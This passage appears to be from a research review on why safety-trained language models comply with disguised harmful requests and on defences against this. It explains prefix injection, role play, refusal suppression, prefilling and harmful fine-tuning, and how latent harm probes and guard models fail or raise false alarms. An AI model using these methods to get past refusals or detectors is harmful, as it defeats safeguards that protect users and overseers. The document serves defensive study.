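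Mismatched generalisation fits attacks that change the form of a request. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's LLaMA3-70B conventional safety training and then sent it harmful requests hidden in program code, and 86.0% of them succeeded. Larger models were often easier to attack. Six attacks succeeded on average 55.2% of the time against Mistral-7B and 79.1% against the larger Mistral 8×7B. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to understand complicated disguises such as code and ciphers, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

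*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) offers a cleaner test because it keeps the meaning of a request fixed and changes only its structure. It compares requests made in one turn or several, with one image or several, and with or without translation. Safety outcomes differed between these structures. Guard models have a similar weakness. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that some of them rely on keywords, so their performance drops when the usual keywords change. Reducing that reliance was not enough to make them robust.

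Narrow coverage is a less satisfying explanation for the three disguises that Jiang and Pan test, because each contains the harmful request word for word in plain English, surrounded by ordinary sentences. Calling the surrounding text unfamiliar is nearly the same as saying that the template is unseen.

The competing-objectives explanation fits refusal suppression better, since each of the attack's style rules looks like an ordinary instruction. If the conflict between objectives matters, refusal suppression should work best against models extensively trained to follow instructions. Jiang and Pan's results after ordinary safety training fit this prediction. Compared with direct requests, refusal suppression raised the attack success rate by 21 points on the base model LLaMA-2-7B, 36 on Qwen and 28 on LLaMA-3.2. Prefix injection instead raised it most on the base model, by 39 points, compared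 with 23 on Qwen and 16 on LLaMA-3.2. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three models differ in many other ways. A bigger problem is that the explanation doesn't predict which objective the model will follow on a new request, so it is easier to apply after an attack has worked than before.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In its tests, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that in 99.5% of refusals by the newer LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, the refusing words came within the first five tokens.

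Starting an answer with a refusal phrase greatly reduces harmful outputs, even in models without safety training. Qi and colleagues forced two base models to begin their answers with such a phrase and then let them continue freely. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% on LLaMA-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% on Google's Gemma-7B. Base models have already learned from the many refusals in their training text how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by changing only the opening of an answer.

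To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they compared chat models with their base versions at each position k of a harmful answer, using the KL divergence:

D_KL( P_chat(· | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) )

The chat model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than afterwards. So once a harmful answer is under way, a chat model continues it much as the base model would.

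The arithmetic of training helps to explain why. If h is a harmful answer, its probability is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, …, h_T | x, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor stays close to one. Little in the training data lowers the second factor. People who write example refusals do not naturally begin with a paragraph of harmful advice and then decline. A model that learns from scores on its own answers soon opens nearly all of them with a refusal, so it rarely produces the harmful beginning that would be penalized.

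Attackers can exploit this by writing the first tokens of the answer themselves, which researchers call prefilling. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and 57.0% of the time when 40 were.

Fine-tuning jailbreaks also change the opening most. Qi and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates of the weights. They then tried protecting the opening during fine-tuning by multiplying the gradient for each token t by a weight:

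w_t = 2σ( β_t · [ log P_chat(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − log P_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ] )

P_θ is the model during fine-tuning, P_chat is the model before it, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models give the same probabilities, so w_t = 1 and training proceeds as usual. As fine-tuning makes a token more probable than it was before, w_t falls towards zero and the updates for that token shrink. A larger β_t makes this happen sooner. β_t was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate run on harmless GSM8K data, the protection reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

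This experiment is stronger evidence than the KL measurements because it intervenes on the opening and shows that refusals mostly survive. But the intervention would offer little protection against a disguise that supplies the opening itself.

Role play and refusal suppression are harder to explain this way, since both leave the model to write its own first words. Because refusals are concentrated in the opening, nothing stops the answer once the model starts to comply, but that doesn't explain why the disguise makes it start.

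Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering may depend less on the opening. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, tested 32 open models against 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, were all reasoning models, and the researchers attribute their safety to the reasoning. That seems plausible, but the models' developers may also have trained them more thoroughly for safety.

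### Dependence on the chat format

Chat software wraps each request in fixed tokens that mark where the user's text ends and the model's answer begins. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models judge harmfulness largely from these markers. A token's hidden states can draw only on the text up to that point, so the closing markers are the last place information about the request can collect before the answer starts. They call this reliance template-anchored safety alignment, where "template" means the chat format, not a disguise template.

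Researchers examined six chat models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, and measured how much weight the last position before the answer gave to the request and to the markers. On harmful requests, the weight shifted from the request towards the markers.

Such weights show where a model may be drawing information from, but they don't show what determines its decision. Leong and colleagues therefore also copied hidden states from a harmless request into the processing of a harmful one, and measured the effect on compliance:

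effect = P(comply | harmful request, with copied states) − P(comply | harmful request)

Copying the states at the markers increased compliance more than copying the states at the words of the request. Interfering with the markers alone made models comply with harmful requests whose wording had not changed. Common jailbreaks also disturbed the signs of harmfulness at these positions, which links the finding to disguised requests.

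Other experiments suggest that refusals depend on the prompt's format. Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened safety in all five prompt formats they tested, but that formats with the model's chat markers were generally safer than plain text. Yuan and colleagues devised an attack that strips out the chat format and presents the request as text to be continued. It succeeded 90.0% of the time on LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, compared with 3.0% for well-known persona prompts. The attack also rewords the request, so the missing markers may not fully explain its success. A fine-tuning customer may be unable to use the attack if the provider's software adds the markers.

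One could object that the markers matter only because they come just before the answer. Any decision about how to begin the answer, such as which language to use, has to pass through those last few positions. If so, dependence on the chat format would be the same problem as refusal in the first tokens, seen from the input side.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some evidence that the markers are special. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally introduce the model's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the hidden states there. Harmful content was much easier to detect at the inserted tokens than at the last token of the answer, and it became easier as the answer grew. Inserting a line break instead worked far less well, so position alone doesn't explain the effect, at least in the middle of an answer.

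### When the disguise writes the opening

Prefix injection on LLaMA-2-7B, where the disguise writes the agreeing words instead of asking for them, is the clearest case of a refusal that never gets its turn. If the words take up k tokens, the model starts writing at token k + 1, with probabilities

P(y_{k+1} | x, y₁, …, y_k)

Safety training made a refusal likely at the first token of the answer, but the disguise has already filled that position with words of agreement. Those words also sit between the fixed heading that introduces the answer and the first token the model writes.

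This account fits the high success of prefix injection after a harmless AGNews upload. Jiang and Pan also varied the poison ratio on that task, with these attack success rates in per cent:

| Defence | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 66.1 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary safety training | 70.3 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| RepNoise | 77.9 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
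| Vaccine | 70.8 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| Booster | 76.4 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 61.3 | 65.2 |
| BackdoorAlign | 72.3 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| PTST | 72.3 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 75.1 | 71.7 |

The rate ranges from 66.1% to 77.9% with no harmful examples and from 66.2% to 84.0% at a poison ratio of 10%. These ranges largely overlap, so even a perfect filter on uploaded data would have achieved little here. With ordinary safety training, removing every harmful example from the 10% upload would have lowered the rate from 79.7% to 70.3%.

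Oddly, the model without added safety training has the lowest rate in the first column. One possible reason is that LLaMA-2-7B is a base model and answers questions poorly until it is trained to answer them. Harmless instructions in the alignment data could provide that training. A few harmful examples could too, which would fit the jump to 85.7% at a poison ratio of 5%. Jiang and Pan did not test this explanation.

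In the zero-poison column, the customer still fine-tunes the model on harmless news stories, which alone can weaken refusals. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that harmless data made models much easier to jailbreak when it resembled the data used for safety training. The table doesn't include a test before any fine-tuning, which would be needed to separate the effect of the disguise completely. It also lacks direct requests at zero poison, which would show how much the disguise adds.

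It also covers only one disguise, one task and one model, in the format most favourable to the attacker. Poisoning seems to matter far more on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it more than tripled the success rate of disguised requests. The disguise may account for most of the attack's success only where a model's refusals were weak to begin with, or where the attacker can write the first words of the model's reply.

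### Training on more disguises

If refusal training covers too few kinds of request, one remedy is to add more. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMAGINE, a method that generates artificial jailbreaks to add to the training data. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts near one another, to find where real jailbreaks differ from the existing safety data. It then generates instructions to fill that gap and repeats the process, shifting the kind of text it produces each time. Liu and colleagues report that attacks succeed significantly less often on Qwen2.5, Llama3.1 and Llama3.2, with no loss of usefulness.

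IMAGINE could prepare a model for variations on known attacks before anyone uses them. It seems less likely to cover a wholly new kind of disguise, because known jailbreaks guide what it generates. Enough variety might teach a model to disregard whatever surrounds a request, but Lyu and colleagues found that safety examples of other kinds did not prevent compliance with requests that mixed maths and harm. A good test would withhold an entire family of disguises, such as all role play, from both the known jailbreaks and the generated ones, and then attack the model with that family.

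### Refusing at any point in an answer

Another remedy is to train the model to refuse after it has begun to comply. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. Half the time they left out the harmful beginning so that the model also kept its ordinary refusals. After this training, prefilling 40 tokens succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. An attack that automatically searches for text to add to the request succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's answers to general instructions were almost as good as before.

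Yuan and colleagues' method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), goes further. For a harmful request x with a refusal r and a harmful answer h, it minimises

L(θ) = −log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k) − Σ_t log P("sorry" | x, h₁, …, h_{t−1})

averaged over the training examples. The first term resembles Qi and colleagues' method: the model sees a harmful beginning of random length k and learns to continue with a refusal. The second term trains the model to begin a refusal at every position of the harmful answer, so each example provides as many lessons as the answer has tokens.

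On LLaMA3-70B, DeRTa reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%, while the average helpfulness score fell only from 81.9 to 81.4. The second term was essential against the code disguise, which succeeded 88.0% of the time with harmful beginnings alone, 28.0% with the second term alone, and 21.5% with both.

Most of DeRTa's remaining failures came from the code disguise and from an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. The rewriting attack succeeded 24.0% of the time. Of 200 requests disguised with persona prompts, 82 got past conventional safety training, but DeRTa stopped 79 of those. In 41 cases the model started a harmful answer before breaking it off, so some harmful text still reached the user.

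These results are encouraging for disguises not yet invented, because DeRTa's safety data consisted of harmful requests from BeaverTails and contained none of the six attacks. Its refusals probably carry over because they are tied to the answer, and harmful advice tends to look alike however the request is disguised. If so, an attacker could get past the defense by having the model answer in an unusual form, which may be why the code disguise still works fairly often.

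A more recent method, Staged-Competence, also makes refusal training reach deeper into the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a measure of how strongly the model suppresses each token of an unsafe answer rose from 3.3 with standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to 9.0 with Staged-Competence, averaged over tokens 20 to 100 and three models. But the unsafe answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so we can't infer from this measurement how the method handles new disguises.

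Customers of a fine-tuning service can also train a model out of refusing partway through a harmful answer. Each harmful example contains a complete answer, so training on it raises the probability of the next harmful token at every position, including those where the model had learned to stop. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model held up better than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still jailbreak it.

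## Whether the model still recognises a disguised harmful request

A model that answers a disguised harmful request may still carry a signal in its hidden states that the request is harmful. If so, a provider could read that signal and block the request, rather than teach the model to refuse every new disguise. Jiang and Pan build their defence on this idea, which depends on three premises. Disguised harmful requests must be separate from harmless ones in the model's hidden states. That separation must reflect harmfulness rather than topic, wording or the fact that the model is about to refuse. It must also survive the customer's fine-tuning. There is good evidence that the two groups separate, conflicting evidence about why, and very little evidence about whether the separation survives fine-tuning.

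### Disguised requests in the hidden states

Jiang and Pan first guessed the opposite, that defences fail on new disguises because the model cannot tell a disguised harmful request from a harmless one. To check, they plotted each request's embedding from a safety-trained model using t-SNE, a method that shows long lists of numbers as points on a page, keeping close neighbours together where possible. The harmful requests, both direct and in all three templates, appeared apart from the film reviews, news stories and maths problems.

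The plot is only suggestive. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the width of a gap on the page means little, and a picture gives no error rate. To get one, Jiang and Pan trained a separate model that they call LLM-Classifier. It computes an embedding h(x) of the request x, and one further layer turns this into a probability:

P(harmful | x) = σ(w·h(x) + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The training data were the direct harmful requests from the alignment stage and harmless requests from Alpaca, so the classifier met none of the three templates before the test. It still caught nearly everything. These are the attack success rates in per cent, for each model used inside the classifier:

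| Request | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Prefix injection | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Role play | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8.1 |
| Refusal suppression | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

One summary table in the paper swaps the figures for role play and refusal suppression. The figures above follow its detailed results.

The highest of these rates was 8.1%, for role play on LLaMA-3.2, compared with 53.0% under ordinary safety training. Both defences were trained only on direct requests. Learning to detect harmful requests therefore carried over to new templates far better than learning to refuse them.

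Jiang and Pan do not specify whether training changed the whole language model inside the classifier or only its final layer. If it changed the whole model, the result shows that a model can learn to separate disguised requests, but not that its hidden states already separated them before this training.

A bigger problem is that the harmless examples were easy to tell apart from harmful requests. A film review, a news story and a school maths problem differ from a harmful request in both topic and form. A classifier could label them all correctly just by detecting whether a text concerns weapons or drugs, or whether it asks how to do something. The Alpaca examples help a little, because they include ordinary instructions that the classifier had to learn to accept. But neither the plot nor the classifier's test included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen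 computer program, or harmless requests inside the attack templates, which would show whether the template itself makes a request look harmful.

In one form of prefix injection, the attacker writes the first words of the answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) points out that these words come after the request, so they cannot change the hidden states at its end. This guarantees part of the separation between recognising harm and refusing. Across four models from three families, a strong version of the attack made the models comply 95–100% of the time while the signal of harm in the request stayed intact. That guarantee applies to Jiang and Pan's template for LLaMA-2-7B but not to their version for chat models, which changes the request itself.

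Role play and refusal suppression also change the text around the request, so they could weaken the signal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) examines how attack templates affect attention heads, the parts of a layer that mix in information from earlier tokens. The templates suppressed one group of heads, which was enough to make attacks succeed. Another group kept signalling harm, and a detector that used those heads and needed no training was competitive with other detectors. Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and strong safety training, so a model with weak safety training might behave differently.

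### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In most test collections, the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses. Differences in hidden states between harmful and harmless requests might therefore only reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Such a signal would be useless against disguises, because it would disappear whenever a disguise stopped the model from refusing.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recognising harm from refusing by reading hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the chat markers that follow it, just before the answer begins. Removing those markers lowered the refusal rate for direct harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama3-Instruct-8B, and by about 15 percentage points on Llama2-Chat-7B and 17 on Qwen2-Instruct-7B. This fits the dependence on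 the chat format that Leong and colleagues described, and suggests that refusal is determined only once the model has processed the markers.

At each position they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused (μ_harmful) and of harmless requests that it answered (μ_harmless). They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

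Here h is the request's hidden state, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way. A positive score means the request is nearer the harmful group. The informative cases are those where the model wrongly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the hidden states for these cases mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, whatever the model went on to do, but at the end of the markers they grouped by whether the model refused.

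This is a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the end of the request to get a "harmfulness direction", and did the same at the end of the markers to get a "refusal direction". Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make a model refuse. On Llama3, the highest refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so counting refusals cannot distinguish the two.

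Their reply-inversion test was designed to distinguish a direction that carries harmfulness from one that carries only a tendency to refuse. After the user's request, they added a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. The correct reply for a harmless request is therefore "No", which also resembles a refusal. Adding a harmfulness direction should change that reply to "Certainly", while adding a direction that carries only a tendency to refuse should leave it at "No". On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

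The test is clever, but it did not treat the two directions equally. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to all tokens, including the markers, because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also had to reword the question for some models, because these models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. The results still support a harmfulness signal that is partly independent of refusal, at least in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they tested.

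Two later papers report similar results. In *HARC* (2026), the harmfulness and refusal directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the same general structure appeared across five model families. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. Its classifier gave a median score of 0.9984 to harmful requests that the model answered and 0.0079 to harmless ones that it refused. But a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.9171, so the paper does not conclude that the signal reflects harmfulness alone.

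### Latent Guard

If the hidden states register harm even when the model complies, a provider can use them as a detector. Zhao and colleagues built one, called Latent Guard, by averaging the score s at the end of the request over all L layers:

Δ = (1/L) · [ s₁(h₁) + … + s_L(h_L) ]

Latent Guard classifies a request as harmful if Δ is positive. The averages come from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and the detector needs no second model. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a guard model that Meta trained for this purpose. The harmful test cases were requests that had got past the model, either with a jailbreak or unaided, and the harmless ones were questions that the model had wrongly refused. Accuracy in per cent:

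| Model | Detector | Added suffix | Persuasion | Template | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat-7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 45.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama3-Instruct-8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 91.6 |
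| | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 59.4 | 50.0 |

Llama Guard's results vary between models because each model has its own set of successful attacks.

The template column is closest to the disguises that Jiang and Pan study. Latent Guard caught every template request on the two Llama models but only 53.5% on Qwen2, where Llama Guard caught 91.4%. So a template can hide a request from this kind of detector, and good results on one model family don't guarantee good results on another.

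Both detectors had more trouble with persuasion, which rewrites a request so that it appears to have a respectable purpose. In some cases Δ was negative, meaning that the request's hidden states fell among those of harmless requests. Here the attack had weakened the signal of harm as well as the refusal, so Latent Guard could not detect the request.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports much less favourable results from an attempt to reproduce Latent Guard on 15 models. The monitors worked no better than the model's own behaviour when both raised equally many false alarms. On a set of reworded requests, the median AUROC was about 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

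The reproduction also found a weakness in how Latent Guard is built. Zhao and colleagues included some harmful requests that the model had answered when computing the harmful average, which should make the average depend less on refusal. But safety-trained models answer almost none of the requests in the collections used, so in 14 of the 15 models, at least 95% of the examples in that average were still requests the model had refused. Latent Guard may therefore partly detect resemblance to refused requests. This does not invalidate the reply-inversion results, but it makes Latent Guard's accuracy weaker evidence that the signal is harmfulness.

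### What probes learn

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) present a more direct challenge in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state in seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test requests came from the same collections as the training data.

The probes failed badly on harmful requests from new collections. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, then tested them on two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. Accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 43.4% on these sets, and from 79.2% to 95.2% on Dolly, a new set of harmless instructions. The probes therefore labelled most new requests harmless, whether they were or not, rather than guessing at random. Phrasing may be one reason. One of the harmful training sets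 consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe might learn to treat instructions as harmless, including AdvBench's requests, which are also instructions.

Several further experiments suggest that the probes relied on wording and sentence form. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short runs of words, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data. The probes' high accuracy on familiar data is therefore little evidence that they detected harmfulness, although they may not have used the same cues as the classifier.

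Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless copies as malicious. After GPT-4o paraphrased the copies, the probes correctly labelled 82.7% to 100% of them as harmless. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the probes also tended to label unfamiliar text as harmless, which had made them miss new harmful requests and could partly explain the improvement.

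The probes raised false alarms on 40–80% of the harmless questions with alarming words in the XSTest collection. A fine-tuning service that relied on these probes would turn away many honest users with questions about medicine or computer security.

Word-matching explains only part of the probes' performance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with classifiers given only the text, both trained on XSTest. On XSTest, the probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. On OR-Bench, a collection by other authors, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The hidden states contain information beyond the words, but a probe captures less of it on a different dataset.

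A score threshold set on one collection of requests could also miss most harmful requests from another, even if the probe still ranked them above harmless ones more often than not. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe requests caught only 19–34% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench, because the probes gave those lower scores.

### Asking the model in words

Models in which these probes failed could still identify harmful requests when asked directly. Wang and colleagues told three of the seven models to classify each request as malicious or benign in one word. The models were correct on 99.8–100% of the harmless requests in Alpaca and Dolly, 99.2–99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 96.5–99.5% of those in HarmBench. A probe on the largest Gemma model had caught none of the HarmBench requests, but the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it caught 98.5% of them when asked directly. Wang and colleagues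 conclude that the models can judge harmfulness but the probes fail to use this ability.

This is the best argument for having the model answer a question about harmfulness in words, as Jiang and Pan's defence does. But the test was easier than the ones the probes had failed. It didn't include XSTest or the innocent copies, so it doesn't show that asking in words avoids false alarms set off by a suspicious word or phrase. Alpaca and Dolly contain mostly ordinary tasks that even a crude classifier would accept. The harmful requests were direct, and no one had fine-tuned the models to answer them.

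The ability to recognise a disguised harmful request may also depend on earlier training, as all three models already followed instructions. On the base model LLaMA-2-7B, Jiang and Pan found that their harmfulness question helped little without training, since 56.9% of direct requests still succeeded after the attack.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a follow-up to Wang and colleagues' work, combines the two approaches. It applies a probe to the model's hidden states after the model has processed a classification question. This probe ranks malicious requests from new collections better than a probe applied to the request alone, but the gain is modest, around 3 points of AUC on Gemma. On Qwen, the classification question did better than a neutral addition to the prompt on only four of nine datasets. The paper explicitly does not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

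### A new wrapper and a new kind of request

Much of the conflict between these results disappears once we separate new wrappers from new kinds of request. Suppose a detector is trained on harmful requests x from a collection P. With a new wrapper, the input is T(x), where x still comes from P but the template T is absent from the training data. With a new kind of request, x comes from another collection Q, with different subjects or phrasing and perhaps no template.

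Jiang and Pan put their test requests inside new templates that leave the wording of each request intact. The requests seem to come from the same collection as the alignment data, so a detector that has learned what harmful requests in that collection look like can find the same features inside a template. It needs to ignore the surrounding text, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar kind of harm.

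Wang and colleagues test new kinds of request without a wrapper, so their results don't contradict LLM-Classifier's near-perfect scores. However, LLM-Classifier might do badly on HarmBench if its training set were as narrow as theirs.

Zhao and colleagues test both new wrappers and new kinds of request. The added suffixes and the templates are new wrappers, and persuasion falls in between, because it keeps the aim of the request but rewrites the text. For new kinds of request, they used a set of harmful texts that OpenAI had released for testing moderation tools. Without examples from that set, Latent Guard caught between 20.0% and 52.9% of each category of harm on Qwen2 and Llama3. Latent Guard reads the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the clearest signal of harmfulness. Its results are still not much better than the probes' results on new collections, so reading the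 right position is not enough.

Latent Guard on Llama2 seemed to be an exception, catching 79.8–94.1% of each category. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because Llama2 represents different harms more similarly. But the moderation results cover only harmful texts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the Llama2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe messages but accepted only 35.3% of safe ones, so some of its apparent success probably comes from flagging too much.

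Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues may explain why new kinds of harmful request are hard to detect. They computed a separate harmfulness direction for each category of harm in Qwen2. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, whereas the corresponding refusal directions had a similarity of 0.89. They then used the reply-inversion test to see whether subtracting a direction would make the model judge hateful and violent requests harmless. Subtracting that category's own direction produced "No" every time, but subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time. The model seems to hold several related signals of harm, so a detector built from some categories may miss others.

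Adding a few examples of the new kind can fix much of this. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of harmful examples from the moderation set, such as 50 from one category, Latent Guard caught at least 83.3% of the harmful examples in every category on Qwen2 and Llama3. They did not report how many more harmless texts it then rejected.

Earlier exposure to similar data may also explain why the results on XSTest differ. Latent Guard correctly accepted 78.5–100% of the XSTest questions that the models had refused, while Wang and colleagues' probes raised many false alarms on the same collection. But the harmless examples Zhao and colleagues used to build Latent Guard included other XSTest questions, which the models had answered, whereas Wang and colleagues used no such questions to build their probes.

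### After fine-tuning on harmful examples

Most of this evidence comes from models that no customer has fine-tuned. LLM-Classifier doesn't show whether the separation remains after fine-tuning, because it is a separate model that the customer never modifies. Running this separate model also takes extra memory.

Zhao and colleagues tested this directly by fine-tuning models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, then sending them harmful requests that were not in the training data. The models now answered these, but Δ hardly changed, even with 400 examples, so Latent Guard would still have classified the requests as harmful. Part of the tendency to refuse also survived. The researchers took the difference between hidden states at the end of the markers for harmful requests that the model now answered and for harmless ones. Adding this difference to other harmless requests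 still produced refusals, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples.

They claim robustness only to "the tested narrow finetuning attack", and their training data gives a reason for this caution. To get compliant answers, they subtracted the refusal direction from each model's hidden states and recorded what it wrote. Each model could already produce these answers once its tendency to refuse was weaker, so training on them may have required little other change. Answers from another source, with a different style or unfamiliar content, might alter more of the model. They also applied the loss only to the answers, so training put no direct pressure on how the model represented the requests.

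Zhao and colleagues used a realistic number of examples in this experiment but no disguise template, whereas the customer in Jiang and Pan's paper repeatedly trains the model on one. The result therefore doesn't show whether the signal persists when a model learns to associate a particular template with compliance.

Further training can also change how often a probe flags harmless requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes from the original models flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding requests. The same probes flagged 38–68% when applied to distilled versions, which developers had trained further on another model's answers. This training was not an attack, so a provider that reuses a detector after each customer's fine-tuning job would need to recheck its false alarms even when the customer is honest.

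## Checking the request before the model answers

In a pre-generation check, the provider judges whether a request is harmful before the model starts to answer. A probe or Latent Guard can make this judgement from hidden states. In MetaDefense, Jiang and Pan ask the fine-tuned model in words whether the request is harmful and take the judgement from its next-token probabilities.

### The question and the verdict

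After each request, the server adds a fixed question: "Is this query harmful or harmless? It is 100%". The text breaks off where the word "harmful" or "harmless" should come next. The server doesn't need the model to write that word. It reads the probability of each and refuses the request if

P("harmful" | x, q) > P("harmless" | x, q)

where x is the request and q is the question. The user then gets a standard message that declines the request as harmful. Otherwise the model starts on its answer.

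The decision depends only on which of the two probabilities is higher. The server would refuse if "harmful" had a probability of 0.04 and "harmless" 0.03, even though the model had put most of its probability on other words. A provider could instead require "harmful" to be several times as probable as "harmless", which would reduce false refusals but let more harmful requests through. Jiang and Pan report results only for the plain comparison.

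As an example with invented numbers, suppose a customer sends a 60-token prompt that puts a 12-token harmful question inside a role-play template.

1. The server runs the 60 tokens through the model and stores their keys and values in the KV cache.
2. It runs the 12 tokens of the question. Each layer compares them with the stored keys, so the model doesn't have to read the request again.
3. After the last token of the question, the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.91 and "harmless" 0.06. The server refuses, and the model generates nothing.

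For a maths problem of the same length, the last step might give 0.02 and 0.95. The server then drops the question's keys and values and generates the answer from the request's 60 cached tokens. It has processed 72 tokens before the answer begins. Without the cache, it would have processed 132, because it would have had to process the request twice. The 0.95 also helps determine how soon the first mid-generation check takes place.

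### Training the model to give a verdict

The model learns to answer the question during the alignment stage. It trains on the provider's alignment data, 5,000 direct harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones from Alpaca. For each request x with answer y, Jiang and Pan build a longer target text:

- harmful request: x → [q, "harmful", y]
- harmless request: x → [q, "harmless", y]

Training then minimises the usual loss over these targets, written ŷ:

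L(θ) = −Σ_(x, ŷ) Σ_t log P(ŷ_t | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_{t−1})

The paper omits the minus sign from this formula. Minimising it as printed would make every target less probable, but the surrounding text describes ordinary next-token training, so the omission is a slip in the notation. The same loss applies to the examples for the mid-generation check.

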